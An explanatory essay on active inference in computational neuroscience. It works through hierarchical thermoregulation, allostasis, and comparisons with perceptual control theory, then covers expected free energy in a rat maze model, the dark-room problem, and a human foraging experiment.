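Only the lowest level acts on the world. Suppose the brain predicts that the elbow is bent at 90 degrees while sensors in the muscles indicate 60. A reflex arc in the spinal cord compares the two and contracts the muscle until the sensors indicate 90. No higher level has to work out the muscle forces. Priorelli and Stoianov regard this as the main difference from optimal control, a standard engineering approach that computes commands to minimise an objective function. In active inference, the reflex only has to translate a sensed position into muscle activity. Its anatomy also supplies the term $\partial o/\partial a$, which had to be stipulated for the thermostat.

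The brain could also cancel the error by accepting that the elbow is at 60 degrees, but then the arm would not move. According to *Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Sense of Agency*, a review of research on the feeling of controlling one's actions, the brain recruits the reflex by setting a sensory goal and suppressing updates to it. The equations above allow a slightly weaker condition, in which some belief in the chain has to resist the reading, but not necessarily the lowest one. If $\pi_o$ is very high, $\mu_1$ stays close to the true position, but the arm still moves as long as the upper belief stays fixed.

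### Warming up before the cold

Let the precisions be $\pi_o = 1$, $\pi_1 = 10$ and $\pi_2 = 100$, and let extra heat raise the reading one for one, so that $\partial o/\partial a = 1$. In the late afternoon the clock moves $\eta$ from 0 to 1. Beliefs settle much faster than a body warms, so the table shows their settled values at three moments. The heating signal is the rate at which the animal increases its heat production.

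| Moment | $\eta$ | $\mu_2$ | $\mu_1$ (°C) | Reading (°C) | Heating signal | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midday | 0 | 0 | 37.00 | 37.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Clock has moved, body has not warmed | 1 | 0.99 | 37.90 | 37.00 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Body has warmed | 1 | 1.00 | 38.00 | 38.00 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the upper level creates an error by changing what the lower level expects, although nothing has disturbed the animal's temperature. The lower loop removes the error in the usual way, by producing heat.

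Suppose that outside the burrow the animal loses heat faster than it can produce it, even at maximum output, and its temperature falls by about 1.5 °C during the outing. Starting at 38 °C, it cools to 36.5 °C. An animal with a fixed set-point of 37 °C would do nothing until it was already cooling, and would cool to 35.5 °C. If its muscles worked poorly below 36 °C, an upper level would have prevented this by warming the animal before it went out.

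Like the thermostat's model, the model that produces this behaviour is wrong about the world, because an approaching cold night does not by itself make anyone warmer.

If the animal is exhausted and cannot produce the heat, the reading stays at 37 °C and the error can only pass to the upper level. With a firm clock ($\pi_2 = 100$) the upper belief stays at 0.99, but with a weak one ($\pi_2 = 1$) it falls to 0.52. In the second case the animal in effect infers from its failure to warm up that the cold is only half as near, which is a bad inference. *Hierarchical Active Inference for Continuous Robot Control* (van Vucht, 2021) reports the same effect in a simulation of several carts, where errors that the lower levels could not resolve passed up the hierarchy.

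Stephan and colleagues propose a further layer that monitors how well the regulation is working and treats such errors, when they persist, as evidence about the agent's control over its own body. They suggest that a belief in low control first produces fatigue, which may be useful because it makes a sick animal rest, and later depression if the belief spreads to everything the person does. This is still a theory, though it makes predictions that brain imaging could test. It addresses a gap in two-level models, which have no variable for the agent's inability to regulate its body and so must attribute the error to another cause.

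### Homeostasis and allostasis

Homeostasis regulates a bodily quantity by correcting deviations from a set-point, as the lower loop does. Allostasis, meaning "stability through change", adjusts the body before a disturbance arrives. Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced the term in 1988, but Ivan Pavlov had found evidence of such anticipation much earlier, when he showed that the stomach and pancreas release enzymes before food reaches them.

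Corcoran and colleagues distinguish two accounts of allostasis within active inference. The account by Stephan and colleagues is close to the example above. Homeostatic reflexes form the lowest layer, and the layer above sets the prior for each reflex. Because that prior is a distribution, the upper layer can change its precision as well as its mean. Body temperature and blood pressure follow a daily rhythm because their priors do, and a reflex holds its quantity more tightly when the prior is more precise. When an animal sees a predator, its heart rate and blood pressure rise although nothing is yet wrong inside its body. The set-points in the lowest layer shift to protect one at a higher level, the integrity of the body as a whole.

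The other account, from Pezzulo and colleagues' *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, concerns behaviour that prevents a need from arising, such as buying food before one is hungry. The agent learns how its internal states change with time and with its own actions, and it evaluates action sequences by their expected free energy. Corcoran and colleagues use this to explain why a hungry person may cook a meal even though fast food would end the hunger sooner. Higher levels influence the reflexes without replacing them, and precision determines how much influence each level has.

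Corcoran and colleagues treat the accounts as complementary, but the accounts differ in what they require of the generative model. The two-level model above can move a set-point, but it cannot weigh cooking against fast food, because that requires a model of what each would lead to. "Allostasis" therefore covers both moving a set-point, which a heating timer can do, and comparing the predicted outcomes of different actions, which it cannot.

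Corcoran and colleagues question even the simpler ability, since the animal may only have exchanged one reaction for another, and now respond to a predator or a clock instead of to its temperature. They answer that the body still changes before conditions do, without any present disturbance. Both points are correct. The equations contain only present values, and the anticipation lies in $g$, which links dusk to warmth because cold has reliably followed dusk. They make a similar point about a horse's winter coat, which grows in response to day length without any decision by the horse.

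The analogy with real physiology also needs care. *Arts engagement, active inference, and allostatic regulation*, a paper on the health effects of art, describes a deep similarity between allostasis and active inference, but notes that claiming the two are formally identical would require specifying the generative model, the errors and the precisions. These were easy to specify for the burrowing animal because its numbers are invented.

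### Powers's hierarchy of controllers

The control theorist William Powers described a hierarchy of feedback controllers, without probabilities, decades before active inference. In his perceptual control theory, an organism acts to keep what it perceives close to an internal reference, his term for a set-point. The output of a higher controller is the reference for the one below it.

In driving, for example, a controller for the car's position in its lane sets the reference for the car's heading, and the heading controller sets the reference for the angle of the wheel. The driver's hands move differently in a crosswind, although no controller contains a plan for crosswinds. According to Stephan and colleagues, each level specifies only the next goal, and no level specifies the movement itself.

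The resemblance to active inference is obvious. Slate Star Codex's *Translating Predictive Coding Into Perceptual Control* (2019) took a popular summary of Friston's principle and called it "clearly just perceptual control theory". For a single loop that is nearly right, since the thermostat's free energy reduces to an ordinary controller once the prior dominates. In a hierarchy the differences are easier to see:

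- In Powers's theory, perceptions pass up and each level computes its own error from them. In predictive coding, the errors themselves pass up.
- Active inference weights each error by an estimated precision. Powers's controllers have gains, but these do not represent how reliable a signal is.
- An active inference agent learns by revising its model. Powers proposed "reorganisation", in which the properties of the controllers change at random while essential variables such as hydration are off target, and stop changing when the error falls.

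Another proposed difference is that action control has anticipatory or "feedforward" aspects in active inference but not in perceptual control theory, a claim that *Active Inference and Human--Computer Interaction* (2024) quotes from Parr and co-authors. This seems too strong for hierarchies, because Powers's scheme allows higher controllers to change lower references. For example, a higher controller that responded to dusk could raise the reference for body temperature in the afternoon.

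*PCT vs. FEP* (2025) compares the theories on a task both can handle, moving a bacterium towards food. A bacterium can only swim roughly straight or tumble into a random new direction. In the Powers-style model, the perceived variable is how directly the bacterium is approaching the target. The model accumulates the difference between this variable and its reference value, and the bacterium tumbles when the total passes a threshold. The free energy model receives the same signal sorted into three categories, and has explicit probabilities for observations and for the effects of its actions. Both models reached the target after a search for suitable parameters. *PCT vs. FEP* argues that perceptual control theory can be understood as a subset of the free energy framework, but that the framework's additional mathematics is unnecessary for this task.

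The simulations cannot show which theory is true of bacteria, because the parameter searches selected for success in both models and used one fixed start and one fixed target. The subset argument is also informal, since the paper compares its diagrams to pseudocode. However, the paper makes a good case for using the simpler model where it works.

No published experiment appears to distinguish between the theories. Powers's followers use the "test for the controlled variable", in which an experimenter disturbs a quantity and checks whether it changes less than it would without control. If opening a window cools a room less than expected, something is probably regulating the temperature. Active inference predicts the same resistance to disturbance, so the test identifies what an organism controls but does not show which theory explains that control.

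A more informative experiment would make one sense noisier without changing the average of its signal. An agent that estimates precision should soon rely on that sense less, whereas Powers's basic controller would keep its gain until reorganisation happened to find a better one. Stephan and colleagues cite many perceptual experiments in which people combine their senses roughly as Bayesian inference requires. These results count against a controller with fixed weights, but they don't refute Powers, because his theory doesn't specify how a perception is computed from the senses, and that computation could include the same weighting.

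### Why the upper level should be slow

A lower loop needs time to reach a new set-point. Suppose it closes 63% of any gap in 20 minutes. If the upper level raises and lowers the set-point over a 24-hour cycle, body temperature follows about 20 minutes late and completes 99.6% of the swing. If the set-point cycles once an hour, body temperature completes only 43% of the swing and is often still rising when the set-point has begun to fall. Levels can work almost independently when the lower one settles before the upper one has moved the set-point much.

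Updating slowly also reduces the effect of noise. If a single temperature reading has a random error of 0.3 degrees, the average of 100 independent readings has an error of 0.03. A belief that changes over hours can pool that many readings, while a reflex has to act on the latest few. Corcoran and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified one-level bacterium. It tumbles at the first sign that food is getting scarcer, so a meaningless fluctuation may make it leave a rich patch. A second level that tracks the trend over many samples can treat the same fluctuation as noise.

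The bacterium is then given a daily clock, and the surrounding fluid thickens on cold nights, so swimming takes more energy. At first the bacterium interprets the extra effort as a sign of a poor location and tumbles more. Over time it associates the effort with a phase of its clock and moves its most energy-intensive activities to the warmer hours. It has no sensor for temperature or light, so its upper level represents the cause only as something external and regular.

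Parr and Friston report that timescales in the brain generally lengthen in the same way, from sensory areas upwards. Slow levels should also be simple. When van Vucht used hierarchical active inference to control a simulated robot arm, deriving joint angles from a desired position, the arm failed to converge properly if the higher levels had more independent states than the lower ones. A higher level is useful because it summarises the level below, which it cannot do if it has more to specify than that level can determine.

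The disadvantage of a slow level is that its expectations are slow to correct. The bacterium becomes active at its usual hour even on an unusually cold morning, when waiting would save energy. This waste is acceptable if such mornings are rare. After a sudden and lasting change, such as a flight from a European winter to an Australian summer, the old expectations can be wrong for a long time.

### One trajectory at a time

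The previous section ended with a heater that would break down tonight unless the controller switched it off for twenty minutes. A hierarchy could prevent this if the danger came at the same hour every night, because an upper level could lower the set-point then. It could not prevent a breakdown on the first night. Corcoran and colleagues describe the limit similarly, saying that an agent with levels but no model of the consequences of its actions can adapt to future circumstances but cannot select among them. A bird with levels but no such model can recognise the songs of other birds but cannot choose which bird to attend to.

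Adding more levels would not remove this limit. Suppose the burrowing animal could stay in tonight and eat stored seeds. A modeller could add a variable for the size of the store, so that a full store keeps the set-point at 37 °C and the animal at home. The animal would then stay in on the right nights, as long as the rule suited its surroundings. But it would not compare staying in with going out, because it only follows the slope of the present $F$.

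*PCT and Beyond* (2016) describes how Powers added memory to his controllers, along with an "imagination mode" in which remembered perceptions travel back up the hierarchy in place of current ones. He suggested this as a possible mechanism for planning. It would let the burrowing animal rehearse a night outside without getting cold. To choose between going out and staying in, the animal would have to rehearse both and would need a way to rank the results.

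## How action sequences are represented and why they need a value

To compare going out with staying in, an agent needs a generative model in which the next state depends on its action. Most active inference models of planning are discrete, meaning time passes in steps and the world is in one of a finite number of states at each step. Engineers call such a model a partially observable Markov decision process. It is "partially observable" because the agent must infer the state, and "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

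Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2017), in *Active Inference*, simulated a rat in a small maze, and a simplified version shows how the method works. The rat starts at the centre. Food is at the end of either the left arm or the right arm, with equal probability, and a cue in a third arm shows which one. The rat can reach any of these places in one step, but once it enters the left or right arm it cannot leave, so it gets no food if it chooses the wrong one.

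### The A, B, C and D of the model

The model has four parts, which the literature labels with letters.

| Part | Contents | In the maze |
|---|---|---|
| A, the likelihood | $P(o_t \mid s_t)$, the probability of each observation in each state | In the left arm, the rat finds food if the food is on the left and nothing if it is on the right |
| B, the transitions | $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, u_t)$, the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action $u_t$ | "Go to the cue" moves the rat from the centre to the cue; no action moves the food |
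| C, the prior preferences | A probability distribution over outcomes that favours the desired ones | Food +2, neutral 0, empty −2, as log preferences before normalising |
| D, the initial states | $P(s_1)$, the probability of each state at the start | The rat is certainly at the centre; the food is on the left with probability 0.5 |

"Neutral" is the outcome at the centre and at the cue, where the rat finds no food and expects none. "Empty" is the outcome in the wrong arm. Each state combines the rat's location with the side the food is on, so four locations and two sides give eight states.

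The agent can predict the result of any action without moving, by applying B and then A. At the start, it gives "centre, food left" and "centre, food right" a probability of 0.5 each. The B for "enter the left arm" transfers these probabilities to "left arm, food left" and "left arm, food right". A then gives a probability of 0.5 for food and 0.5 for an empty arm.

C describes what the agent wants, in the form of a prediction, while A, B and D describe how it thinks the world works. Da Costa and colleagues call this an optimism bias, because the model treats preferred observations as more likely. To turn the log preferences into probabilities, we take their exponentials (7.39, 1 and 0.14) and divide each by the total of 8.52. The rat "expects" food with probability 0.87, a neutral outcome with 0.12 and an empty arm with 0.02. The logarithms of these probabilities, before rounding, are −0.14,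 −2.14 and −4.14. Each is 2.14 lower than the original log preference, so the differences between them, which are all that affect choices, stay the same. We chose these preferences for the example, and how an agent comes to have preferences is a separate question.

Notation varies somewhat between papers. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) uses a capital C for the prior over courses of action and a lower-case c for the preferences.

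### Planning as inference

An action sequence, written $\pi$, lists one action for each time step. The active inference literature calls this a policy, but in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, a policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. "Go to the cue, then wherever it points" is a single policy in reinforcement learning. In active inference it corresponds to two action sequences, "cue, then left" and "cue, then right", and the rat settles on one after seeing the cue.

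Friston and colleagues' original rat had two moves and considered ten sequences. Four began with waiting at the centre, four began with the cue, and two entered a food arm and stayed there. For each sequence, the rat kept a separate set of beliefs about past and future states. The sequence itself is one more variable in the generative model:

$$P(o_{1:T}, s_{1:T}, \pi) = P(\pi)\,P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(o_t \mid s_t)\prod_{t=2}^{T}P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, \pi)$$

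Because $\pi$ is a hidden variable like the position of the food, the agent can infer it. The agent starts with a prior over sequences, updates that prior as observations arrive, and acts on the result. This is planning as inference, which active inference adopted from earlier work. Parr and Friston describe it as a choice among models. Each sequence is a model of what will happen, and the models differ only in the transitions they imply.

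Oddly, an agent can therefore be unsure what it has been doing. In the 2017 simulation, the arm with the reward delivered it 98% of the time, but on trial 12 the rat got an unexpected null outcome. Its beliefs then spread over three sequences: the one it had actually followed, one in which it had stayed at the cue, and one in which it had gone back to the centre. A real rat in an empty arm presumably remembers where it walked, so this uncertainty seems to be a side effect of the mathematics.

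### Why F cannot rank futures

Variational free energy, $F$, can compare action sequences on past observations. A sequence has a higher $F$ if it implied something other than what the agent saw. But at the start of the maze, the rat has seen only the centre, and that observation was certain under all ten sequences, so $F$ is zero for all of them.

The rat has to choose a sequence before it makes the observations that would distinguish one sequence from another. Revising beliefs does not help either because, as *Deep temporal models and active inference* (2018) points out, beliefs cannot affect outcomes. The remedy Parr and Friston describe is to average over the observations the agent predicts for each sequence.

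The average alone does not produce sensible behaviour, which is easiest to see by trying it with A, B and D and leaving out the preferences. There are two ways to do this:

- If the agent keeps its predicted belief $Q(s \mid \pi)$ whatever it observes, the joint probability in $F$ is $P(o \mid s)\,Q(s \mid \pi)$. The terms in $Q(s \mid \pi)$ cancel, leaving the average of $-\ln P(o \mid s)$. In the maze, the state fully determines the observation, so every action scores zero.
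- If the agent updates its belief after each possible observation, $F$ falls to the surprise of that observation, and the average is the entropy of the predicted observations. Staying at the centre scores zero because the rat knows exactly what it will see there. The cue and the food arms each score $\ln 2$, or 0.69, because each has two equally likely results. The rat never moves.

The first agent has no reason to choose any action, and the second favors doing nothing. Neither calculation specifies whether food is better than an empty arm.

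### Expected free energy

Preferences enter through a substitution. We can write the joint probability of future states and observations as $P(s \mid o, \pi)\,P(o \mid \pi)$. The second factor is the agent's honest forecast of what it will observe if it follows $\pi$. Expected free energy replaces that forecast with the preferences $C(o)$, and uses the agent's approximate posterior $Q(s \mid o, \pi)$ for the first factor:

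$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s \mid \pi)}\left[\ln Q(s \mid \pi) - \ln Q(s \mid o,\pi) - \ln C(o)\right]$$

The average now covers observations as well as states. For a sequence with several steps, $G$ is the sum over the steps. Parr and Friston note that we can read $C$ as a goal if it does not depend on the action sequence. A goal has to stay the same while the agent compares plans, unlike a forecast, which changes with the plan.

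Regrouping the terms gives the most common form:

$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\ln Q(s \mid o,\pi) - \ln Q(s \mid \pi)\right]}_{\text{epistemic value}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\ln C(o)\right]}_{\text{pragmatic value}}$$

Pragmatic value is the average of the log preference $\ln C$ over the predicted outcomes. If we treat $\ln C$ as a utility, pragmatic value is the expected utility of standard decision theory.

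Epistemic value is the amount by which the agent expects its beliefs about hidden states to change. It equals the agent's current uncertainty minus the uncertainty it expects to have afterwards, and it is never negative. The rat's uncertainty about the food is 0.69 nats. A reliable cue would reduce this to zero, so its epistemic value is 0.69. A cue that was right 80% of the time would leave 0.50 nats of uncertainty and have an epistemic value of 0.19. If the rat closed its eyes, the epistemic value would be zero.

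A change of belief raises $F$ through the complexity term, whereas an expected change of belief lowers $G$. This reversal is one reason people dispute whether the free energy principle implies $G$ or modellers simply chose it. The rest of the argument here depends only on the definition of $G$.

### One step in the maze

The table scores each first move as if it were the only one.

| First move | Epistemic value | Pragmatic value | $G$ |
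|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cue | 0.69 | −2.14 | 1.45 |
| Enter an arm blind | 0.69 | −2.14 | 1.45 |
| Stay at the centre | 0 | −2.14 | 2.14 |

All three moves have the same pragmatic value. The centre and the cue give a neutral outcome, with a log preference of −2.14. A blind arm gives food or nothing with equal probability, and the average of −0.14 and −4.14 is also −2.14. The cue and the arm are better than staying because each would reveal where the food is. (The cue's signal is strictly an outcome too, but the rat has no preference between signals. Including it would add the same constant to every row.)

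The tie between the cue and the blind arm depends on the numbers. If the log preference for an empty arm were −4 instead of −2, the blind arm would be worse than the cue by 1. In Friston and colleagues' original maze, the log preferences were still symmetrical, at +3 and −3, but the arms were only 98% reliable, so finding food in the left arm would leave a little doubt about which side was better. This lowers the epistemic value of a blind arm to 0.60, and the cue is better by 0.10. In both mazes, the cue's greater advantage is that a rat that has seen it can still choose its arm, which a one-step score leaves out.

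Suppose the rat has visited the cue and knows that the food is on the left. $G$ is now 0.14 for the left arm, 4.14 for the right arm and 2.14 for staying at the cue or going back. The maze is the same as before, but the rat's belief has changed. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* emphasizes this dependence on belief. Ordinary reinforcement learning attaches values to states, whereas $G$ is a function of beliefs about states. Friston and colleagues conclude that one can learn to infer but "cannot learn to be curious", because an agent has no fixed mapping from observations to $G$ to learn.

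This is right for a mapping from the current observation alone. The left arm looks the same from outside whether its $G$ is 0.14 or 4.14. But the conclusion seems too strong for a learner that also receives the belief as an input. If $p$ is the probability that the food is on the left, the $G$ of the left arm is

$$G = 0.14\,p + 4.14\,(1-p) - H(p)$$

where $H(p)$ is the uncertainty about the food's side. This formula stays the same however often the belief changes, so a learner could in principle approximate it.

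### Risk and ambiguity

The score has a second form that is often easier to compute. By Bayes' rule, an observation says as much about a state as the state says about the observation, so $\ln Q(s \mid \pi) - \ln Q(s \mid o,\pi)$ equals $\ln Q(o \mid \pi) - \ln P(o \mid s)$. Substituting this into the definition gives

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[Q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,C(o)\right]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid \pi)}\left[H[P(o \mid s)]\right]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

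Risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the predicted outcomes from the preferred ones. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about the observation that would remain even if the agent knew the state. For the blind arm, the predicted probabilities of food, neutral and empty are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, which gives a risk of 1.45. The ambiguity is zero because the food's side determines what the rat finds.

The unreliable cue shows how risk and ambiguity differ. A cue that is right 80% of the time has the same risk as a perfect one, 1.45, but adds 0.50 of ambiguity, so $G$ is 1.95. A broken cue that pointed left or right at random would add 0.69, making $G$ 2.14, the same as staying put. The broken cue is as unpredictable as the perfect one, but the rat would learn nothing about the food from it. If $G$ rewarded unpredictability alone, an agent would keep watching static on a television. *Active Inference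 as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) compares avoiding ambiguity to looking for lost keys under a streetlight, where a person can see whether they are there.

However, an action can have a lower $G$ because it provides information that the agent cannot use. Suppose the maze has another arm with a lottery, already drawn but hidden, whose possible outcomes are food with probability 0.867, a neutral outcome with probability 0.117 and an empty arm with probability 0.016. These probabilities match the rat's preferences exactly, so the risk is zero. The draw determines the outcome, so the ambiguity is also zero, and $G$ is 0. For certain food, $G$ is 0.14. A rat that minimises $G$ therefore gives up certain food for a slightly worse gamble, because it would also learn the result of a draw that won't matter afterwards.

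Stronger preferences for food make the difference smaller but never reverse it. In ordinary decision theory, information has value only if it could improve a later choice. Friston and colleagues connect epistemic value to this older idea in the 2017 paper, but the lottery shows that the two can differ. A defender might reply that animals rarely know in advance which information will be useful, so a general appetite for it could serve them well. That is plausible for a rat in a new environment, but it would justify curiosity only as a rule of thumb, not as the correct way to value every piece of information.

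The two forms of $G$ are equal when the preferences are about observations. In the 2024 paper, the preferences are also about hidden states, and the risk term compares predicted states with preferred ones. Epistemic and pragmatic value then give only a lower bound on the score, because the posterior implied by the agent's preferences generally differs from what the agent would actually believe after acting. The implied posterior describes the states that would best explain an observation if the world were as the agent wants it.

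Whether an agent's preferences are over observations or over states affects its behaviour. An agent that prefers a "high" thermometer reading can satisfy that preference by putting a candle under the thermometer, but this won't satisfy an agent that prefers a warm room, provided that agent's model includes the effect of candles on thermometers.

### From scores to choices

To turn scores into choices, active inference uses a softmax function, which gives each sequence a probability that falls exponentially with its $G$:

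$$P(\pi) = \frac{e^{-\gamma G(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'} e^{-\gamma G(\pi')}}$$

The precision $\gamma$ sets how strongly the agent favours the better sequences. When $\gamma = 0$, it chooses at random, and when $\gamma$ is large, it almost always takes the best one. In the maze, going to the cue or to either food arm scores 0.69 better than staying. With $\gamma = 1$, each of these three moves is twice as likely as staying, so the rat makes each with probability 2/7 and stays with probability 1/7. With $\gamma = 4$, each is 16 times as likely as staying.

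Entering either food arm without first visiting the cue has the same $G$ as visiting the cue. The rat is twice as likely to enter an arm only because there are two arms and one cue. Softmax probabilities depend on how the modeller divides the options, so listing "enter an arm at random" as a single action would change the prediction even with the same preferences.

At low precision $\gamma$, the rat sometimes fails to go to the food even when it knows where the food is. From the cue, with the food on the left, it enters the left arm with probability 0.78 when $\gamma = 1$ and 0.999 when $\gamma = 4$. In Friston and colleagues' 2017 model, the rat infers its own $\gamma$, which rises when new observations lead the rat to expect a lower $G$ than before. They suggest that dopamine signals this precision in the brain. Their simulated signal shifts from the reward to the cue as the rat learns,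 as recordings of dopamine cells have shown in real animals.

The formula above gives only the prior over sequences. Once the agent has made some observations, it also subtracts the $F$ of each sequence, so the posterior is a softmax of $-F - \gamma G$, where $F$ accounts for the past and $G$ for the future. Parr and Friston add a term for habits, which makes some sequences more likely regardless of where they lead. To choose its next action in the simplest scheme, the agent adds up the probabilities of all sequences that begin with the same action and takes the action with the highest total.

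### Removing one half of the score

We can find out what each half of $G$ does by removing it. The table repeats the one-step scores and adds three variations.

| Agent | Cue | Blind arm | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full $G$ | 1.45 | 1.45 | 2.14 |
| Flat preferences, food not yet located | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| Flat preferences, food located | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| No epistemic value, food not yet located | 2.14 | 2.14 | 2.14 |

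Flat preferences give food, neutral and empty a probability of 1/3 each, so every outcome has a log preference of −1.10, and $G$ is 1.10 minus the epistemic value. The rat explores by going to the cue or into an arm, because either would reveal where the food is, but it is indifferent between a full arm and an empty one. Once it knows where the food is, it has nothing left to learn, and every action scores 1.10, including the one that leads to the food. In the third row, the choice of arm is no longer blind, but the arm's score is the same whether it holds food or not. An agent without preferences therefore explores only until it has nothing left to learn, and then has no basis for choosing between actions.

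The fourth row removes epistemic value and keeps the preferences, and all the first moves now tie. A rat that scores only the outcome of its next move has no reason to look at the cue before choosing an arm, or to leave the centre at all. If it looked further ahead, it would have a reason to check the cue, because seeing the cue makes food more likely later. The one-step comparison therefore shows that epistemic value can motivate an agent to seek information before it has worked out what the information is for, but not that seeking information requires epistemic value.

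With both halves of $G$, an agent can switch from exploring to using what it knows without a separate rule for when to do so. In the 2017 simulation, Friston and colleagues ran 32 trials in which the food's side changed at first and then stayed the same. For about 20 trials, the simulated rat went to the cue first and then to the food. After that, it was confident enough about the food's side to have almost nothing left to learn from the cue, so it went straight to the food and had two steps there instead of one. The timing of the switch depended on the rat's preferences and on how strongly its initial beliefs resisted new evidence, both of which Friston and colleagues set. The simulation shows that $G$ can produce this pattern, but not that real rats follow it for this reason.

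### The dark room

The rat that minimised the average surprise of its own forecasts never left the centre of the maze. Critics of the free energy principle have long argued that organisms minimising surprise should likewise find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing surprising would happen. But real animals play, explore and look for food. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith repeated the objection in a recent book and concluded that perception and action must have some further purpose.

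In 2012 Thornton, Friston and Clark published a discussion of the dark-room problem as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. Thornton, the information theorist, imagines going to a football match and finding the players running around the edge of the pitch. He can reduce his surprise by deciding that it is an athletics meeting, but only because he already has a model of athletics. He uses the example to pose a dilemma. If we can assume whatever model an agent needs, the claim that agents reduce surprise is true by definition. If we can't assume any substantive model, surprise depends only on how often each sensation occurs, and an agent would do best to stay in a dark room.

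Friston replies that surprise depends on the model, as it does for the fish out of water. The objection confuses how variable sensations are with how improbable they are under the agent's model. Suppose an agent's model gives darkness a probability of 0.05 and divides the rest equally among eight daytime scenes. In a dark room its sensations do not vary, but each has a surprise of 3.00. Outdoors, where the eight scenes vary at random, the surprise is only 2.13, so the agent would do better to leave the room. If the model instead gave darkness a probability of 0.95 and divided the rest equally among the daytime scenes, the surprise would be 0.05 in the room and 5.08 outdoors, and the agent would do better to stay. Friston points out that animals like this live in caves.

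This reply defeats the usual form of the objection, since minimising surprise does not by itself lead an agent into a dark room. But it accepts the first half of Thornton's dilemma. Friston says that "Dark-Room agents can only exist if they can exist", and that the tautology is deliberate. He compares it to the circular reasoning in natural selection, where an animal exists because it is fit and its existence is what makes it fit. On this view, the principle describes organisms that exist but does not provide a mechanism that explains how they do so. He adds that evolution and learning shape the model, and that both also minimise free energy over longer periods.

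The philosopher Clark agrees with most of this but worries that the story is "a little bit too accommodating". It fits a huge range of lifestyles, including the cave-dweller's and ours, so we cannot tell from the principle alone which one to expect. He thinks it is an empirical question how much of the human mind the principle explains and how much depends on accidents of evolution and culture. Thornton objects more sharply that the principle depends on these other influences working properly but cannot explain how they operate.

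The maze shows how much the rat's behaviour depends on its preferences. Suppose we swap two of them, so that a neutral outcome has +2 and food has 0. $G$ is now 2.45 for entering an arm blind and 0.14 for staying. This rat looks at the cue once, because it still values information, and then never enters an arm. It minimises $G$ just as the hungry rat does, and differs only in its preferences, C, which the modeller chose.

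*The Problems with Prediction* (2017) divides the dark-room problem into three worries: whether the theory has empirical content, whether it can specify the surroundings that an organism seeks, and whether it can account for exploration. The 2012 reply concedes much of the first and answers the second by saying that evolution and learning specify those surroundings. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) separates exploration from the dark-room problem, arguing that explaining why an animal avoids a senseless environment does not explain why it actively seeks new states. In the discrete model, epistemic value explains this seeking, but only temporarily. A curious rat leaves the dark room to find out what is outside, but if it has flat preferences, it has no reason to stay outside once it knows.

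Two later defences of the theory add little to the 2012 reply. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) claims that adding expected free energy "elegantly solves the dark-room problem", but explains this by saying that humans, unlike bats, do not expect to spend long in the dark. This explanation appeals to prior preferences and would work equally well without epistemic value. More usefully, the paper shows that where the minimum of free energy lies depends on whether the modeller gives the agent preferences. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* (2026) answers Godfrey-Smith by repeating that surprise is relative to a model, and that what an organism minimises has to be worked out case by case. This is correct, but Godfrey-Smith's conclusion still holds in another form, since if there is more to life than reducing surprise,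 the theory puts the rest into the model.

### A test with apples

If a modeller can explain any behaviour by choosing suitable preferences, the theory needs tests of predictions that come from other parts of $G$. The most distinctive part is the value of information. In *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model with that value describes people's choices better than models without it.

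Twenty-five participants each played 120 rounds of a game in which they collected apples that earned them money. In each round, they chose between two paths. The safe path always gave 6 apples. The risky path gave 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12, and its odds depended on a hidden context that changed at random. It gave 12 apples 55% of the time in the good context and 0 apples 55% of the time in the bad one. Before choosing, a participant could usually give a ranger one apple to learn the context. The participants knew the rules but not the odds, so they had to learn both the context of the present round and how many apples the risky path tended to give in each context.

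The theory has a term for each. The value of learning the context is the epistemic value defined above. The value of learning the odds is a second term, for information about the likelihood A itself, which $G$ includes when the agent is unsure of its own model. Zhang and colleagues fitted three models to each person's choices: active inference with both kinds of information, and two basic reinforcement learning models, one with a model of the task and one without. Active inference scored best on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a model for having more adjustable parameters.

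The participants almost always paid the ranger when they could. When they knew the context was good, they nearly always took the risky path. In the bad context they tried the risky path at first and later mostly avoided it, but still took it occasionally near the end. The active inference model did not reproduce those late choices, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to forgetting.

Paying the ranger is weak evidence of curiosity, because it also increased the number of apples a participant could expect. The risky path yielded an average of 9.6 apples in the good context and 2.4 in the bad one. Without the ranger's information, either path was worth 6 apples on average. With it, a participant who knew the odds could expect 9.6 apples in the good context and 6 in the bad one, an average of 7.8, or 6.8 after paying. Early trips down the risky path in the bad context are slightly stronger evidence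 of curiosity, but a participant who wanted only apples, planned ahead and did not yet know the odds might also have tried it. Neither of the reinforcement learning models had a bonus for exploring, so the comparison supports some kind of information term, but not specifically the one in $G$.

A less noticed result may count against $G$. When participants did not know the context, they chose the two paths about equally often. Both paths had the same average payoff, but the risky one also gave information, some of it about a context that was about to change. If preferences rise in proportion to apples, $G$ should favour the risky path. Participants may have disliked the risk just enough to offset the value of the information, or they may have given little weight to information they could not use.

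Zhang and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp and found that $G$ correlated with activity in frontal regions during both choices. Pragmatic value correlated with brain activity during both choices too, and during the second choice its strongest correlation was in the same region as that of $G$. The recordings are therefore weak evidence that the brain computes the particular combination of terms in $G$.

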